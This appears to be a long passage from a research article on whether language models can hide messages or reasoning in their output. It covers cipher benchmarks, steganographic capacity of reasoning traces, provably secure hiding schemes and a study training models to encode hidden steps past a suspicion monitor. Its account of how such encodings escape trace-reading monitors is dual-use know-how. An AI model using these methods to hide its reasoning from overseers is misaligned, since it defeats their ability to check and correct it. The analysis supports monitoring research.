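| o1 | 60% | 79% | 15% | 7% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 59% | 11% | 0% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38% | 3% | 25% | 1% | 9% |

Atbash reverses the alphabet, so a becomes z and b becomes y. Vigenère changes the shift from letter to letter according to a keyword, which the model had to infer. Because only exact matches count, the scores understate per-letter accuracy. If errors are independent, a score of 83% on texts averaging 134 characters means about one wrong letter in 700.

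Much like GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o could often decode rot13 but hardly ever Atbash, which is no more complicated but probably less common on the web (*CipherBank* didn't measure how common the ciphers are). OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better on Atbash than on rot13, as one would expect from a model that works out the rule and applies it. This suggests that training models to reason had already made their accuracy depend less on how familiar a cipher is. But o1 still wasn't reliable, scoring only 15% on reversed text, which needs no alphabet arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't trained as a reasoning model, had the best overall score.

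These models are now about two years old, and the results from 2026 are harder to compare because the tests differ. The high score on cipher puzzles in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* came from a model trained on worked solutions. In *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol recovered the hidden text in 94.2% of cases, but the agents seem to have had a ready-made decoding skill, so this doesn't measure unaided reading. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break real cryptographic schemes. The Claude models tended to name attacks from the literature, while in one case GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 derived the attack from a mathematical identity without citing any source.

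None of the three repeats the test with 25 shifts, so we can't tell from them whether the newest models still do better on familiar shifts than on rare ones. A model that can derive an attack on a real cipher can probably move letters back two places if it can write out the steps. GPT-4's failures are therefore better evidence of how models acquire such skills than of what current models can do.

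### Ordinary words in unusual pieces

Ciphered text is unfamiliar to models both because the strings are strange and because the tokenizer cuts them into small pieces. Zheng and colleagues isolated the second factor by giving models plain English split into single characters.

Splitting tokens at random points did less harm. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%.

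Unusual splits also helped Llama with tasks other than counting letters. When each character was its own token, its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.4% at finding words to fit an acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at identifying what a piece of code does. The largest gain was in arithmetic. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 · 000 · 0. When the researchers grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

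When models read letter-by-letter text, they seem to rely on putting the words back together rather than on handling letters well. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this inside three models in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. At its best layer, Gemma-2-9B had recovered about 96% of the original tokens. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers subtracted the recovered words from the model's internal state, starting in the early layers. Blocking the flow of information between letters of the same word also hurt performance.

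So a model can read "t h i n g" because the letters spell a word it knows, but it has to shift the letters of "guvat" before they do. This is probably why a model can cope so well with odd segmentation and still fail at ciphers, though Yang and colleagues didn't test ciphers. Their recovery score is also an imperfect explanation of how well models cope. On one set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B recovered more of the words than Qwen-2.5-7B (70% against 54%) but lost 36 percentage points of accuracy, while Qwen lost two. The score may miss some of what Qwen does, or a model may recover a word without being able to use it.

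In the 27 languages that Ghosh and Jyothi tested, random cuts also did less harm than splitting words into single characters. Random cuts lowered performance by an average of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. As a control, Ghosh and Jyothi picked unusual splits whose token counts were within 5% of the normal count. Most of the loss remained, so unfamiliar pieces lower performance even when the token count is nearly normal.

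Training on many different splits of the same English examples raised Qwen's accuracy in all the languages, from 78% to 82% on normal text and from 72% to 75% on randomly split text. The share of accuracy lost to random splitting hardly changed (8.5% before and 8.6% after), so the model mostly got better at the task, although Ghosh and Jyothi describe the result as improved robustness.

### Reading is easier than writing

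In nearly all of these tests, the model reads text in an unusual form and answers in ordinary English. McCoy and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could write in rot13. It correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from rot13 but correctly encoded only 21%.

McCoy and colleagues saw a similar split with Pig Latin, a children's language game that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds a syllable. Versions of the game differ in the syllable they add to words that start with a vowel. GPT-4's accuracy at writing Pig Latin ranged from 23% to 42% across versions, varying with how often each version appears in web text. Its accuracy at reading didn't differ significantly between versions. The researchers suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending may be easier for a model than producing one.

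The effect of answer probability suggests a more general reason why encoding may be harder than decoding. Decoding produces English, so a model's knowledge of likely English text can help it correct an uncertain letter. That knowledge doesn't help when the model encodes, because the output is gibberish, and it may bias the model toward a more familiar string.

Zheng and colleagues found a sharper contrast of this kind when they compared models at different stages of training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training teaches it to answer questions, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning. When given a question split into single characters, base models produced text like "I aam glade tio hear", while post-trained models answered fluently.

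The base models did understand oddly split words. When asked to repeat one, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the post-trained version 92.0%. But neither could reliably tell oddly split words from misspelled ones: they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat the text as full of typing errors, but the base model continues in the same style, while the post-trained model has learned to answer properly however the question looks.

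The separation between question and answer was essential. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model without the markers that divide one speaker's turn from the next, the spelling score of its answers fell from 0.79 to 0.07. This is discouraging for private codes, because a model that reasons in a code has to continue its own strange text within a single turn. That is closer to what the base model does than to answering a question about strange text.

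*RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) made new languages by applying a letter-substitution cipher to ten real ones, including French, Hindi and Turkish. It then tested how well models, mainly GPT-5.1, could translate them to and from English. GPT-5.1 couldn't undo the cipher, even with step-by-step instructions, so it had to treat the text as a foreign language. Dictionary entries, three example translations and notes on grammar improved its translations into English but hardly helped in the other direction. An automatic grader gave the worst possible score to 88% of the translations into English and 99% of those into the ciphered language.

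Bafna and colleagues set a harder task than using a known cipher. GPT-5.1 had to use an unfamiliar vocabulary and another language's grammar, and its dictionary had gaps. Their result shows how little a model can write in a code from a handful of examples, but it doesn't show what a model could do with training. Fang and Marks's rot13 model shows that a developer who pays for the training can teach a model to write a cipher.

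### Segmentation, rarity or steps?

Models may do badly on ciphers because the tokenizer splits the text into small pieces, because the cipher is rare in the training data, or because decoding takes too many steps. A typical cipher test changes all three factors at once, so the most useful comparisons are those that come close to changing only one.

| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
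| Same English text in single characters (Zheng and colleagues) | Segmentation | Models keep 62% to 91% of their performance |
| Same text in odd pieces, similar token count (Ghosh and Jyothi) | Token boundaries, but not length | Most of the loss remains |
| Shift of 2 against shift of 3 (McCoy and colleagues) | Mainly rarity | 2% against 76% |
| Shift of 12 against shift of 13 (Prabhakar and colleagues) | Mainly rarity | Accuracy jumps at 13, despite the extra step |
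| Shifts of 4 to 12 (Prabhakar and colleagues) | Mainly the number of steps | Accuracy declines |

Prabhakar and colleagues' experiment best separates the explanations because it tests the same set of answers at every shift. Rarity and the number of steps predict opposite results for a shift of 13, and the spike there supports rarity. The decline across the less common shifts needs another cause, and the number of steps fits it well. Segmentation isn't fully controlled, because the answers always have two tokens but their ciphered versions can split differently from one shift to the next. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if those differences favored 13 in particular.

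For GPT-4, rarity explains most of the difference between shift ciphers, and the number of steps explains much of the rest. Fine segmentation seems to be a smaller problem, at least for reading. Its effect on writing is less certain, because none of these experiments varied how finely a cipher's output splits while keeping the cipher the same. The near-perfect score on number sequences doesn't isolate this effect either, because swapping letters for numbers changes the segmentation, the familiarity of the symbols and the kind of answer all at once.

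Rarity is also the easiest obstacle to remove through training. A developer can fine-tune a model on thousands of examples of a cipher that is rare on the web, but the cipher still requires extra steps per letter and extra tokens.

### Learning a word code from examples

If ciphers are hard because of rare strings and letter arithmetic, a word-for-word code should be easier, since it uses familiar tokens and needs no arithmetic. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn such a code from examples in the prompt, without training. They replaced between 10% and 60% of the vocabulary with other tokens of similar frequency, so that "school" might become "apple" wherever it appeared. The model then saw 20 solved problems in this code, such as product reviews labeled positive or negative, and had to solve a new one.

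A model could score well just by reading the words that hadn't changed. To control for this, the researchers made a second version in which "school" became a different random token each time, so there was no code to learn. The gap between the model's scores on the two versions measures how much of the code it learned.

The consistent code gave better results than the random one in 13 of 16 combinations of model and task, but the differences were small, ranging from half a point worse to 9.5 points better. More examples helped on some tasks. With 50 solved product reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.6% under the consistent code and 72.5% under the random one. On a test of pronouns, the gap between the codes stayed under two points however many examples the model saw. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did better overall, but its gap was no wider.

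The test setup made even these modest gains easier to achieve. The researchers chose solved problems that contained the swapped tokens from the test question, and the model only had to read the code, not write it. Current models may well learn faster than these ones from 2024, but each example can still teach only the pairs it contains. A few sentences of ciphered text can show every letter of the alphabet, while the model can't know the code word for a word that hasn't appeared in the examples. A word code therefore saves tokens in every answer but takes more examples to learn.

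## How much information can be hidden without extra tokens

A text can hide information in its choice of synonyms while staying short and reading normally. Replacing "school" with "apple" also keeps the text short but makes it read oddly. The amount of information that synonyms can hide depends on how many such choices the text contains and how predictable they are.

### Counting the choices

Suppose a sentence works equally well with "big", "large", "huge" or "vast". A reader who knows what each word stands for can get one of four messages from the choice, which is two bits, since 2² = 4. In general, a choice among k equally suitable words carries log₂ k bits. The bits from separate choices add up, so a text with 50 choices among four words can carry 100 bits, enough for four seven-digit numbers. This adds no tokens if every option is a single token.

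Most sentences offer far fewer free choices. Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki (2017), in *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs*, report that systems that altered a finished text hid one or two bits per sentence, so hiding 100 bits would take 50 to 100 sentences. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, review 148 methods and call low capacity an inherent limitation of this approach, because a finished text leaves little room for changes.

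Fang and colleagues got a higher capacity by hiding bits in every word. They split the vocabulary at random into bins, each standing for a pattern of bits, and had a small neural network choose each word from the bin that matched the next bits of the message. The table gives their results for Twitter messages. Perplexity measures how unexpected the words are to a language model, so lower perplexity means more natural text.

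| Bins | Hidden bits per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 135 |
| 2 | 1 | 191 |
| 4 | 2 | 381 |
| 8 | 3 | 833 |

With four bins, the system hid about 32 bits in an average tweet, while the best earlier system for Twitter hid 2.8. But the words in a bin weren't synonyms, so the network often had to choose a word that didn't fit. When it could also use ten very common tokens that carried no hidden bits, the perplexity with eight bins fell to 477 and the capacity to 1.53 bits per word.

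### The entropy limit

Synonyms are rarely equally common. Suppose ordinary text uses "big" half the time, "large" a quarter of the time, and "huge" and "vast" an eighth of the time each. A writer who uses all four equally often hides two bits per choice, but "huge" and "vast" then appear twice as often as they do in ordinary text.

The writer can keep the usual word frequencies by letting common words stand for short bit patterns and rare words for long ones. In a random message, a given one-bit pattern comes up half the time, a two-bit pattern a quarter of the time and a three-bit pattern an eighth of the time, which matches the frequencies of the four words. Each choice then hides an average of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, which is also the entropy of the choice.

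No method can hide more without disturbing the frequencies. The reader has to recover the message from the text, so the message can't contain more information than the text does. A secret key shared by writer and reader doesn't raise the limit, because the key is chosen before the message and reveals nothing about it:

H(message) ≤ H(text, given the key) ≤ H(text)

If the text follows its ordinary probabilities, the last term is the entropy of ordinary text. Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, calls it well established that the size of the largest perfectly secure message equals this entropy. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a method that approaches this limit as the text gets longer, if each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones.

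KL divergence measures any change in the frequencies. If P is the ordinary distribution and Q is the distribution with a hidden message, the divergence is D = Σ P log₂(P/Q). For the writer who uses all four synonyms equally often, D = ½ log₂ 2 + ¼ log₂ 1 + 2 × ⅛ log₂ ½ = 0.25 bits per choice, which in this example equals the amount by which the writer exceeds the entropy limit. Someone who knows both distributions gains an average of 0.25 bits of evidence per choice about which one the writer is using, so 100 choices typically give odds of about 33 million to one. When D is zero, the distributions are identical and no test can tell them apart.

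### Room in a reasoning trace

Zhao and colleagues measured the entropy of QwQ-32B's reasoning over 10,000 traces (115 million tokens), using the model's own probabilities. Outside recurring phrases, the average was 1.27 bits per token. At that average, 1,000 such tokens can hide at most 1,270 bits. A seven-digit number takes log₂ 10,000,000, or about 23 bits, so those 1,000 tokens can hide at most about 54 such numbers, and hiding one number takes at least 19 tokens of cover text.

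Stock phrases can hide less information because the first word largely determines the rest. Many other phrases could appear in place of "Let me reconsider," but after "Let me" only a few continuations are likely. In two-token phrases, the second token had about 0.85 bits of entropy, 33% below the average elsewhere. In phrases of 16 tokens or more, the later tokens averaged about 0.27 bits. Three-token phrases were an exception, with about as much entropy as other text, probably because many of them mark a change of direction in the reasoning.

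These phrases, which Zhao and colleagues later turned into single tokens, cover 15.2% of a trace. Even if each token in them carried only 0.27 bits, 1,000 tokens of a whole trace could still hide at most about 1,118 bits, 12% less than if the trace had no such phrases. Capacity is also uneven across the rest of the trace. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models generated roughly 80% of their reasoning tokens with high confidence, so most of the capacity is in the other 20%.

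The amount of information that can be hidden also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the sampling software favors likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the text has no entropy, and anyone who reruns the model on the same prompt can spot a departure from its normal output.

Some of the entropy is also risky to use. If a model is equally likely to write 17 or 19, the choice has one bit of entropy, as it would between two equally likely synonyms, but only one of the numbers is right. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026), which hides four bits at a time by choosing among a model's 16 most likely tokens, warns that hiding a message in a numeric or logical token may break the chain of reasoning. A scheme that preserves the model's probabilities would pick the wrong number only as often as ordinary sampling does. A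 model using a scheme that doesn't preserve them would do better not to hide information in those tokens, which lowers the usable capacity below 1.27 bits.

### How close existing schemes come

Researchers use two main measures of capacity. The embedding rate is the number of hidden bits per token. The utilization rate is the number of hidden bits divided by the total information in the text, Σ −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. A scheme can have a low embedding rate but a high utilization rate if the text is very predictable.

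In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, Pang and Bai (2026) tested their own scheme and seven others on open models with about seven billion parameters. They generated 1,000 texts of up to 800 tokens with each scheme, at a temperature of 1. Ordinarily sampled text had an entropy of 0.82 bits per token for Mistral and 1.56 for Qwen2.

| Scheme | Mistral: bits per token | Mistral: utilization | Qwen2: bits per token | Qwen2: utilization |
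|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discop | 0.41 | 40% | 0.74 | 44% |
| Meteor | 0.60 | 63% | 0.96 | 59% |
| Shimmer | 0.64 | 78% | 1.15 | 84% |
| SparSamp | 0.81 | 87% | 1.36 | 91% |
| List decoding (Pang and Bai) | 0.79 | 98% | 1.60 | 99% |

The two measures don't match perfectly, presumably because each scheme wrote different texts. On Mistral, for example, SparSamp hid slightly more bits per token than list decoding did. Limited samples can even push utilization above 100%. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports some such figures and attributes them to sampling bias. Its own scheme kept utilization around 100% for messages of up to 8,192 bits. Pang and Bai also trained a classifier to recognize text with hidden messages, and it scored about 50% on their scheme's output, no better than guessing.

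The same scheme hides less information in the output of a model that writes more predictably. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the length of the secret message as a share of the length of the text hiding it. Three established schemes reached 3.7% to 5.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, but 3.0% to 3.8% on an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The paper attributes the drop to the second model's lower entropy.

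Their own method reached 15% to 17% on the first model and about 10% on the second. Part of this gain probably comes from compressing the secret message with a language model before hiding it, since a shorter message needs less room. The method has no proof of security, but three detectors identified its output only 49% to 57% of the time.

### What the schemes need

Pang and Bai's scheme shows how a program can get so close to the limit. It works by elimination:

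1. The sender and receiver start with the same list of about a million possible openings for the message.
2. A random-number generator, seeded with their shared key, assigns each opening a token drawn from the model's probabilities.
3. The sender writes the token assigned to the true opening. The receiver repeats the assignment and strikes out every opening with a different token.
4. Both lengthen the remaining candidates by adding bits until the list is long again, and go on to the next token.

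A token with probability 1/8 leaves about an eighth of the receiver's list of possible messages, so the receiver learns three bits. A token with probability 0.99 removes only about 1% of the list, but many such small reductions add up. Discop and Meteor decode bits one token at a time, so they lose much of the information in predictable tokens. At the end, 20 check bits identify the true message, with about a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

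The sender samples each token according to the model's probabilities, so the text looks ordinary to anyone without the key. Four of the six provably secure schemes that Yan and colleagues compare leave the distribution exactly unchanged at every step.

These methods have demanding requirements. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the two sides must share the identical model, starting prompt, key and sampling settings. Pang and Bai's program also needs the full list of token probabilities at every step, and it makes up to a million draws from them for each token it writes.

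A model writing by itself has no such program, and it can't see in advance the random numbers that the sampling software uses to pick each token. To write "large" on purpose, the model has to make "large" far more likely than usual at that point. These changes in probability also have to balance out over the whole text, so that each word keeps its normal frequency. Suppose "large" means that the lamp is on, and the lamp is on 90% of the time. Without a key, "large" turns up in nine choices out of ten, whatever its normal frequency. A key fixes this by changing what the words mean from place to place in a way that looks random.

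An unaided model would have to store a key in its weights or derive one from the prompt, then apply it inside each forward pass. Even if the key stayed secret, the model's developer might detect the encoding by running the model on the same text and inspecting the probabilities. If nearly all the probability shifts between "large" and "big" where an ordinary model would divide it between them, something else is influencing the choice.

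One requirement is easier to meet when a model writes for its own later use, because the sender and receiver are then the same model with the same context. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) describes another way to achieve perfect security, in which the sender draws ordinary texts until one happens to match the message. This doesn't help a model writing a single trace, because matching ten bits takes about 1,000 draws on average and the model gets only one draw per token.

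### The square-root law

A writer who knows the ordinary frequencies only roughly can hide much less. Suppose a text contains n choices between "big" and "large", and ordinary writers pick "large" 10% of the time. If the writer uses m of these choices to encode hidden bits, "large" appears in about half of them instead of 10%, which adds about 0.4m uses. In ordinary text, the number of uses of "large" varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3√n. The message is hard to detect only while the number of added uses is small compared with this variation.

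| Choices in the text | Standard deviation of the count | Hidden bits that shift it by one standard deviation | Hidden bits per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 7.5 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 75 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 750 | 0.00075 |

A text 100 times as long hides only ten times as much, because chance variation grows with the square root of the length. The KL divergence gives the same answer. In Filler's simplest case, each of n symbols is a 1 with probability p, and the writer replaces a fraction β of them with symbols that are 1 with probability q. For small β, the total divergence in natural-log units is approximately

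D ≈ nβ²(p − q)² / [2p(1 − p)]

To keep D fixed as n grows, β must shrink as 1/√n, so the number of replaced symbols, βn, grows only as √n. A writer can also hide information in the choice of which symbols to replace. The amount of hidden information then grows as √n log n, still more slowly than the length of the text.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for more realistic covers. The proof assumes that each symbol depends only on the one before it, that the writer changes symbols independently, and that the changes leave some statistical trace. Filler assumes the detector knows the ordinary distribution completely, but adds that the law applies whenever the detector can do better than chance. Ker adds that the secret key must grow at least in proportion to the message for the writer to reach even the square-root capacity.

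Most of the experiments use images. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three ways of hiding data in images against four detectors and found that the results closely matched the law. In one of these experiments, which Filler reproduces, the largest message that could be hidden at a fixed detector error rate grew as the image size to the power of 0.53 or 0.54, close to the 0.5 that the law predicts.

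Not everyone accepts the law as a general limit. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking it "with a pinch of salt", because other models of the problem allow the hidden message to grow in proportion to the length of the text. The dispute is mainly about which hiding methods are realistic. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) explains that perfect security requires the sender to know the cover distribution, which nobody knows perfectly for digital media. A language model, unusually, outputs its distribution at every step. An outside program can follow those probabilities exactly and avoid the law's limit, which is how the schemes in the previous table keep a steady rate per token.

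A model that has learned its own convention is probably closer to the image case, since its synonym choices would match normal frequencies only roughly. Its text doesn't satisfy the proof's assumptions, because a word can depend on something pages earlier. Ker conjectures that the law also holds for covers in which the influence of earlier content fades quickly enough, but it isn't clear that this happens in reasoning traces. If the law applies to them, a trace ten times as long could safely hide only about three times as much information.

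The law also applies across many separate texts, which favors developers. If a model hides a few bits in each of a million answers, its developer can count words across all of them. But the developer has to run this count and include the right words. A monitor that reads traces for signs of bad intent doesn't count words, so it could miss messages much larger than the law's safe limit.

### Cutting the same text differently

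A model's output is a sequence of tokens, and different sequences can spell the same text. With the toy tokenizer, there are two ways to build "th" (as t · h or th) and three ways to build "ing" (as i · n · g, in · g or ing), so there are six ways to cut "thing":

| Cut | Tokens |
|---|---|
| th · ing | 2 |
| th · in · g | 3 |
| t · h · ing | 3 |
| th · i · n · g | 4 |
| t · h · in · g | 4 |
| t · h · i · n · g | 5 |

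The first is the canonical tokenization, the one the tokenizer produces. A free choice among the six would carry log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, without changing the visible text. There are three ways to cut "the", so "the thing" can be cut in 3 × 6 = 18 ways, and as Zheng and colleagues note, the number grows exponentially with the length of the text. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts 78 ways to cut "Hello, world" with a real tokenizer, so a free choice among them would carry 6.3 bits.

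Almost none of this capacity can be used without leaving a trace. In the "Hello, world" example, the canonical cut has most of the probability. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) finds more generally that the canonical cut has nearly all of a text's probability. The other cuts remain possible because a model gives every token sequence some probability above zero, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes. If the canonical cut of "thing" had a probability of 99% and the other five shared the rest equally, the entropy would be only 0.1 bits, compared with 2.6 bits if all six were equally likely.

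Unusual ways of splitting a word also add tokens. Using all six splits of "thing" equally often would take 3.5 tokens on average, compared with two for the canonical split, an inflation ratio of 1.75. Hiding information in segmentation therefore adds more tokens than hiding it in synonym choice, even though the printed text looks identical.

The hidden information is also easily lost. All six cuts print as "thing", and tokenizing the printed word again gives th · ing every time. A message in the cuts can survive within a single trace, because the model takes its own tokens as input and models can read oddly cut text fairly well, but it is lost if software converts the trace to text and tokenizes it again for another model or a later turn. A monitor that only sees text would miss the message, but a developer who keeps the original tokens can find every unusual cut by comparing them with the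 canonical ones.

### When the receiver cuts the text differently

The same ambiguity causes trouble for schemes that hide messages in word choice. In an example from Yan and Murawaki (2025), *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, the sender's model writes " no" and "body" as two tokens, but the receiver's tokenizer turns the text "nobody" into one. The receiver's program then looks up the wrong token. Because later probabilities depend on earlier tokens, a single error can ruin the rest of the message.

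Yan and Murawaki hid random 128-bit messages using three open models. Extraction failed about 10% of the time for Llama-2-7b, 7% for Qwen2.5-7b and 5% for Swallow-7b. They also generated 1,000 samples of ordinary text for each model and length, and measured how often retokenizing the text produced different tokens.

| Model | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
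| Llama-2-7b (English) | 3.9% | 8.1% | 17.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7b (Chinese) | 8.7% | 11.1% | 18.1% | 66.4% |
| Swallow-7b (Japanese) | 3.9% | 5.0% | 9.6% | 34.2% |

Fewer than 0.6% of tokens were affected, but a longer text is more likely to contain at least one of them. A 128-bit message takes 21 to 64 tokens at the two to six bits per token that Yan and Murawaki report on, so failure rates of 5% to 10% are roughly in line with the figures for 25 and 50 tokens.

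Before the program chooses a token, their method removes any that the tokenizer would split differently. This prevents the errors but slightly changes the probabilities. Yan and colleagues still list combining error-free extraction, an unchanged distribution and low computing demands as an open challenge.

A simple convention about synonyms avoids the problem, because the word "large" stays the same however a tokenizer splits it. But it leaves most of the capacity unused, since it relies on only a few word choices per sentence and ignores the small amounts of information that all the other tokens could carry.

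### Room for hidden working

The intermediate results of a small computation would fit easily under the entropy limit. Suppose a model adds ten seven-digit numbers and has to keep nine running totals. Each total is below 100 million, so it takes at most 27 bits. All nine need about 240 bits, less than a fifth of the limit for 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

At 1.27 bits per token, hiding the nine totals takes about 190 tokens of cover text. At the one or two bits per sentence of the older synonym systems, it takes 120 to 240 sentences. With a tokenizer that groups digits in threes, a model could write the same totals openly in about 27 tokens, plus a few for spaces. Hiding them adds no tokens only if the model was going to write the cover text anyway.

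Limited capacity therefore doesn't rule out hidden reasoning, at least for small computations. But the calculation assumes that the model can work out each running total, encode it in the wording and read it back in time for the next step. The programs that come close to the limit only encode and decode a message that already exists. Even without such a program, Schulz and colleagues found it much easier to teach models to hide a message than to reason through hidden steps.

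## Why reasoning in a hidden code is harder than writing one

A model that reasons in a hidden code has to solve a problem and disguise its working at the same time. In September 2026, Schulz and colleagues measured how much harder this is than doing either alone. They tried three ways of getting models to do both: worked examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

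### The set-up

Each test combines an ordinary request, such as a question from a chatbot user, with a hidden task that takes several steps. The model answers the request and encodes the result of each hidden step in that answer. It then writes its solution to the hidden task on a separate last line, which the researchers remove before a monitor reads the text.

The hidden steps go into the answer because models have little control over their chain of thought. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026), frontier models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. Schulz and colleagues turned the chain of thought off so that this weakness couldn't explain a failure.

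The first hidden task is the lamp problem from the earlier example. The second is to keep a running total and record its remainder after division by 3. The third is a shell game, in which a ball sits under one of five cups and each move rearranges the cups.

The shell game is included because the other two tasks have a shortcut. The lamp's final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, so a model can count the flips in parallel without tracking each state. In the shell game, the order of the moves matters. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow only a limited number of moves before it has to write down where the ball is.

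There are three types of code. Formatting codes record a value in the appearance of a word or sentence, or in the spacing around it, without changing the wording. The word code represents each value with one of a few ordinary words, which aren't chosen to avoid suspicion. The choice code records a value in a decision that the request leaves open.

Messaging and steganographic reasoning use the same codes on the same requests, but only the messaging prompt lists the values to hide. For encoded reasoning, the researchers removed the ordinary request and had the model write only its reasoning steps in the word code.

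A model may solve the hidden task internally, so a right answer doesn't prove that it reasoned in the code. Each model therefore also answered the task without writing any steps, and only accuracy above this baseline suggests that the code helped.

The monitor, GPT-5-mini, scored each text from 1 to 10 for content that didn't seem to serve the request. Ordinary answers averaged 1.0 to 1.5, and answers with conspicuous insertions 7.0 to 9.9. The monitor had no description of the codes, but one that did could read the formatting codes directly.

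### Training on worked examples

Fine-tuning gave the models the most help. They trained only on the part of each example answer that carried the hidden steps. The table shows how many training steps each model took to get 95% of the hidden values right.

| Model | Sums: messaging | Sums: steganographic reasoning | Cups: messaging | Cups: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
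| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | – | – |

Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps, while messaging took 300 to 2,100. Steganographic reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging in six of the eleven combinations of model and task, and the models never learned it in the other five. At 16 examples per step, Qwen needed about 8,000 examples to learn messaging with sums and about 163,000 to learn steganographic reasoning.

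The failures follow no clear pattern. The model gpt-oss-120B learned the cup task, which is harder in theory, but not the sums. Whether a run counts as "never learned" also depends on when the researchers stopped it. They stopped three of the failed runs after about ten times as many steps as messaging took, and the other two after twice as many. Qwen needed twenty times as many steps as messaging to learn the sums, so it would have counted as a failure if they had stopped it at ten times.

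Qwen's progress was also sudden. The share of answers with all nine values right was zero until step 4,300 and below 10% until about step 9,500, then passed 90% within about 900 more steps. Part of this jump comes from requiring all nine values to be right. If errors are independent, raising the accuracy on each value from 77% to 99% raises the share of fully correct answers from about 10% to 91%. Still, a developer who tested for fully correct answers at step 9,000 would have had little warning of the jump.

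### Reinforcement learning stalls after two steps

In reinforcement learning, the model had to find the behavior for itself, although the prompt still described the code. Schulz and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B on the lamp problem with five instructions. Apart from a small bonus for a well-formed answer, the reward for the two hidden behaviors was

reward = a × [1 − 0.1(s − 1)]

Here a is the fraction of hidden values recorded correctly and s is the monitor's suspicion score. An answer with every value right earned 1 if it looked innocent and 0.1 if it was blatant.

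The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps. In steganographic reasoning, its accuracy leveled off and was 69% after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. It always recorded the first value correctly but was close to chance from the third value on. It had apparently learned to record about two of the five steps and guess the rest, which would average 70%.

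The pressure to look innocent doesn't explain the failure. The messaging task used the same monitor, and the suspicion score in the reasoning run fell from 6.2 to 1.0 early in training, so the model learned to look innocent even though it didn't learn to reason in the code.

A badly chosen code doesn't seem to explain the difficulty either. When Qwen designed its own codes for ten instructions, it reached 98% in encoded reasoning and 99% in messaging within 140 steps, but its steganographic reasoning stayed between 54% and 59%.

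### What prompted models can do

Schulz and colleagues gave eight frontier models a description of a code and two worked examples, without training the models. The hidden tasks had ten steps. Claude models often refused these prompts, so the researchers left those models out.

Several models hid the values accurately in messaging without arousing suspicion. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 87% of values right with an average suspicion score of 1.2. Almost no model did both in steganographic reasoning, where the first few values were right and the rest were no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models computed the first few steps internally and then wrote them down, which is only messaging. To get further, a model would have had to read its last value back from its own text.

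On the cup task, GPT-5.5 was the only model whose encoded reasoning beat its baseline, and no model's steganographic reasoning did. Up to five examples improved GPT-5.5's encoded reasoning but not its steganographic reasoning. On the lamp problem, all 49 of GPT-5.5's inconspicuous answers with one formatting code were right, compared with 45 of 50 when it wrote no steps. With this many comparisons, one gain that small could easily be luck.

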